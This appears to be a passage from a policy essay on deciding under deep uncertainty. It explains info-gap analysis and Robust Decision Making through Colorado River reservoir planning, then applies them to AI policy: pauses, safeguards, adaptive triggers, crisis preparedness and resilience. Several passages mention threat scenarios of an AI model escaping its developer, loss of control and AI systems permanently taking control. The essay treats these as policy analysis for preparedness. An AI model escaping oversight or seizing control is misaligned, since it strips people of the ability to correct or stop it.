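Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts with a best estimate and measures how wrong the estimate can be before a policy fails. The most robust policy is the one that tolerates the largest error. If the officials' best estimate of p is 5% and they keep the limit of 65 units, safeguards can tolerate an error of 7 percentage points, doing nothing can tolerate 1.5, and a halt can't tolerate any.

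This is simple, and nobody has to say how likely the estimate is to be wrong. But the choice of policy may depend on the estimate. Suppose officials instead say that a policy fails if it is more than 20 units worse than the best available policy. Safeguards then pass if p is below 18.75%, and a halt passes if p is above 8.75%. An official whose best estimate is 5% should choose safeguards, since a halt fails at that estimate. One whose best estimate is 15% should choose a halt, because the estimate would have to be 6.25 points too high for a halt to fail, but only 3.75 points too low for safeguards to fail.

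So the two officials are back to arguing about p. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has made a similar criticism of info-gap analysis, that the best estimate may be far from the truth when uncertainty is severe. The method is more useful when people agree on a reasonable estimate and want to know how much they are relying on it. Robust Decision Making doesn't need a best estimate, but someone still has to choose which futures to simulate.

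### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. Its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, have fallen to historic lows since a drought began in 2000, and the rules for operating them expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, had to propose new rules.

The Bureau of Reclamation has been investing in better forecasts since 2004, with limited success. It explains in an appendix that scientists don't agree on how to assign probabilities to future flows in the Colorado River. It also thinks that probabilistic projections in its earlier plans failed to convey the real risks and contributed to poor protection against the drought. The agency tried Robust Decision Making with RAND for a 2012 study of the river and used a related approach for the new rules.

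For the Bureau of Reclamation's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), modelers tested each plan in 1,200 futures, which combined many possible river flows with three possible starting levels for the lakes. One test was whether Lake Powell would fall below an elevation of 3,500 feet, or Lake Mead below 975 feet, at least once between 2027 and 2046. Those levels are slightly above the ones at which the dams can no longer generate electricity. The modelers then looked for the average river flow that best predicted failure. In millions of acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers an acre of land with water one foot deep), they found:

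| Plan | Lake Powell likely to fail at or below | Lake Mead likely to fail at or below |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Continue current strategies | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Basic Coordination | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Supply Driven (two versions) | 13.9 | 10.5 or 11.3 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 9.0 | 10.2 |

The modelers could then compare these flows with history. The river's flow averaged 12.7 million acre-feet a year over the 20 years to 2025. If the next 20 years are similar, Lake Powell will probably fall below 3,500 feet under the first four plans but not under the last two. The last two plans fail only in conditions drier than any recorded since 1906. A reader can see this without assigning a probability to any future, and only has to judge whether the next two decades could be as dry as the past two, or much drier.

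The plans that protect the lakes best do so by delivering less water. Taking no action would cut deliveries from Lake Mead by at most 0.6 million acre-feet a year, while Enhanced Coordination could cut them by 3 million. In futures where the flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet, Lake Mead would be below 975 feet in more than half of all months even under the two most protective plans.

The seven states could not agree on a plan, so the draft did not recommend one. In July, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) proposed a ten-year framework under which the government would write new operating rules about every two years, within fixed limits. The modelers could test only a representative version of the framework, because nobody has written the later rules yet. The Secretary of the Interior signed the decision on August 21. According to the U.S. Department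 of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), both lakes had just reached record lows.

The simulations showed where each plan would fail, but not who should give up water. AI policy could have the same problem. Two governments might agree on the conditions under which a pause would fail and still disagree about whose companies should stop first.

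### Deciding in advance when to change course

The river framework is an adaptive plan, which sets in advance the signs that trigger a change. If officials project that Lake Powell will fall below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, they have to consult on further measures. The Lake Mead trigger is 25 feet above the draft's failure level and depends on a projection, so officials should have some time to act.

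A trigger can also relax a policy. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. An AI moratorium could similarly include conditions for ending it, which might reassure people who share Bostrom's worry that it would become permanent.

An adaptive plan can also help people who disagree about p. Suppose one official thinks the risk is 2% and another thinks it is 20%. With the same costs as before, safeguards have an expected loss of 15 units at 2% and 105 at 20%, while a halt has an expected loss of 62 at 2% and 80 at 20%. The two could agree to start with safeguards and halt if a specified warning sign appears. If the sign appears only when the risk is 20%, and appears early enough, the plan matches the better policy in each case, with an expected loss of 15 units at 2%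 and 80 at 20%, ignoring any extra cost of switching.

The adaptive plan's value depends on how reliably the sign appears in time. If the risk is 20% and the sign appears in time in only half of cases, the expected loss rises to 92.5 units. If the sign never appears before the catastrophe, the adaptive plan is equivalent to using the safeguards alone.

### First attempts with AI

AI companies' capability thresholds are triggers too, but a model's abilities are much harder to measure than the level of a lake. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know exactly where the dangerous threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Uncertain thresholds could make it hard for AI companies to cooperate too.

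Mengesha thinks the companies' safety policies focus too much on preventing harm and too little on how the companies would respond together if prevention failed. For example, existing policies have no explicit plan for a model that escapes from its developer but fails to improve itself. Mengesha wants a public authority to write a set of such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then submit plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.

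The authority could compare the plans before an emergency. Suppose an AI company plans to have a cloud provider shut down an escaped model within an hour, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. The authority would notice the conflict while there was still time to fix it. Getting companies to take part would be difficult, because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefits. Mengesha suggests rewards for good plans, such as access to public computing resources, and bonds that companies would lose if they didn't act as promised.

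*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the principles of Robust Decision Making to how governments prepare for AI crises. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms. They favor identifying the capabilities a government needs in many different crises over preparing for the most likely one.

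One study considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control of an AI system, a dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, and wrote a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They then judged whether particular government abilities would be usable, necessary and effective in each scenario, and how using them might harm others.

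The last step ranked the abilities under several decision rules, counting every scenario equally. One rule counted any ability that helped without doing serious harm, and another counted only abilities with no substitute. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. If this result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities decisive enough to stop a crisis. Under that rule, containing an AI system's deployment came first, and mobilizing institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios.

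In this small pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and they don't hold strongly to the rankings. They also used their own judgment instead of a simulation. The Bureau of Reclamation can calculate how a dry decade would affect Lake Mead, but nobody has a comparable model of how a self-improving AI system would affect a government, and running thousands of futures through a poor model would give poor results.

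Ziosi and colleagues are similarly cautious. They describe Robust Decision Making as widely used for climate and disaster risks, but say that the suitability of such decision methods for frontier AI is "largely untested and highly context-dependent". They include ordinary cost-benefit analysis among these methods and consider it poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high.

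### Do the chosen futures hide a probability?

Critics can object that the choice of futures implicitly brings probabilities back into Robust Decision Making. Suppose analysts simulate the AI safeguards in 1,000 futures, with p spaced evenly from 0.1% to 20%. At the limit of 65 units, the safeguards succeed in 60% of them. If the analysts instead include as many futures between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, the safeguards succeed in 90%. The analysts haven't said how likely any future is, but a legislator who hears that a policy "works in 90% of futures" will probably take it as a 90% chance of success.

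Which policy is most robust also depends on how failure is defined. If officials raise the limit from 65 to 75 units, safeguards fail when p is above 14% and a halt fails only when p is above 15%, so the halt goes from the least robust policy to the most robust.

Planners have run into this problem. The US government once used 15 scenarios for emergency planning, and 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities it prepared. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reported complaints that the flow estimates in the Colorado River draft did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change.

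Mengesha and Collins's group concede that bias in choosing scenarios may be impossible to avoid. They make it visible by stating the features in advance and covering every combination. This helps, but they still had to choose when more than one scenario fit a combination, and they picked the more severe one. Most of their scenarios turned out to suit a world of very fast AI progress.

A better defense is that the failure conditions don't depend on how the analysts distribute the simulated futures. Safeguards that remove half of the risk fail when the risk is above 12%, whether 10% or 40% of the simulated futures are above that level. Someone who expects a drier river than the Bureau of Reclamation does can still use its table by comparing the flow they expect with the flow at which each plan fails.

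I think this defense works for failure conditions but not for percentages of futures, so analysts should report the conditions first. The Bureau of Reclamation also partly avoids the problem by giving separate results for average, dry and critically dry futures. The defense doesn't help with a danger nobody thought to simulate. It also doesn't justify a particular definition of failure, which depends on what people are willing to lose, so the test is worth repeating with several definitions.

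### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader reasonably asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts about AI are so unreliable. Robust Decision Making would replace their prediction with a list of the conditions under which restrictions would increase the risk, which is more useful.

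The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* mainly proposes resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever form it takes. Examples include reporting AI incidents and strengthening defenses against cyberattacks. These measures don't require anyone to predict which AI system will cause harm, or when.

The break-even formula shows why this is attractive. If a policy also brings an ordinary benefit, B, whether or not a catastrophe was ever coming, the break-even probability becomes

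p* = (C − B) / (rL).

Suppose better backup systems for hospitals cost $1 billion a year and prevent $1.2 billion a year in losses from ordinary cyberattacks. B is then larger than C, so the policy is worth its cost even if p is zero, and Yann LeCun and Nate Soares could both support it.

But resilience may do little against an irreversible loss of control. A hospital can restore its records after an attack if the attacker is gone and people still run the hospital. If AI systems have permanently taken control, nobody may be left to restore anything. Even Mengesha, who wants much more preparation for failures, accepts that prevention is still the better investment against existential risk. The crisis pilot also gives reason for doubt, because in some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities that the researchers rated had no substitute, and a government that lacked any one of them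 could not respond effectively.

Resilience can still help before control is lost. One of the six probabilities in Joe Carlsmith's argument is a 40% chance that the damage grows out of control. If stronger defenses lowered it to 30%, his total would fall from about 5% to about 4%. The drop to 30% is a guess, and a sufficiently capable AI system might get past defenses that work well against human attackers.

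People who put the risk at 20% should support cheap resilience measures as readily as people who put it at 0.1%, but the people at 20% have no reason to support only those measures. Hospitals can have better backups whether or not governments halt AI development. The case for a halt still depends on how much risk remains with those measures in place and how much of it a halt would remove.
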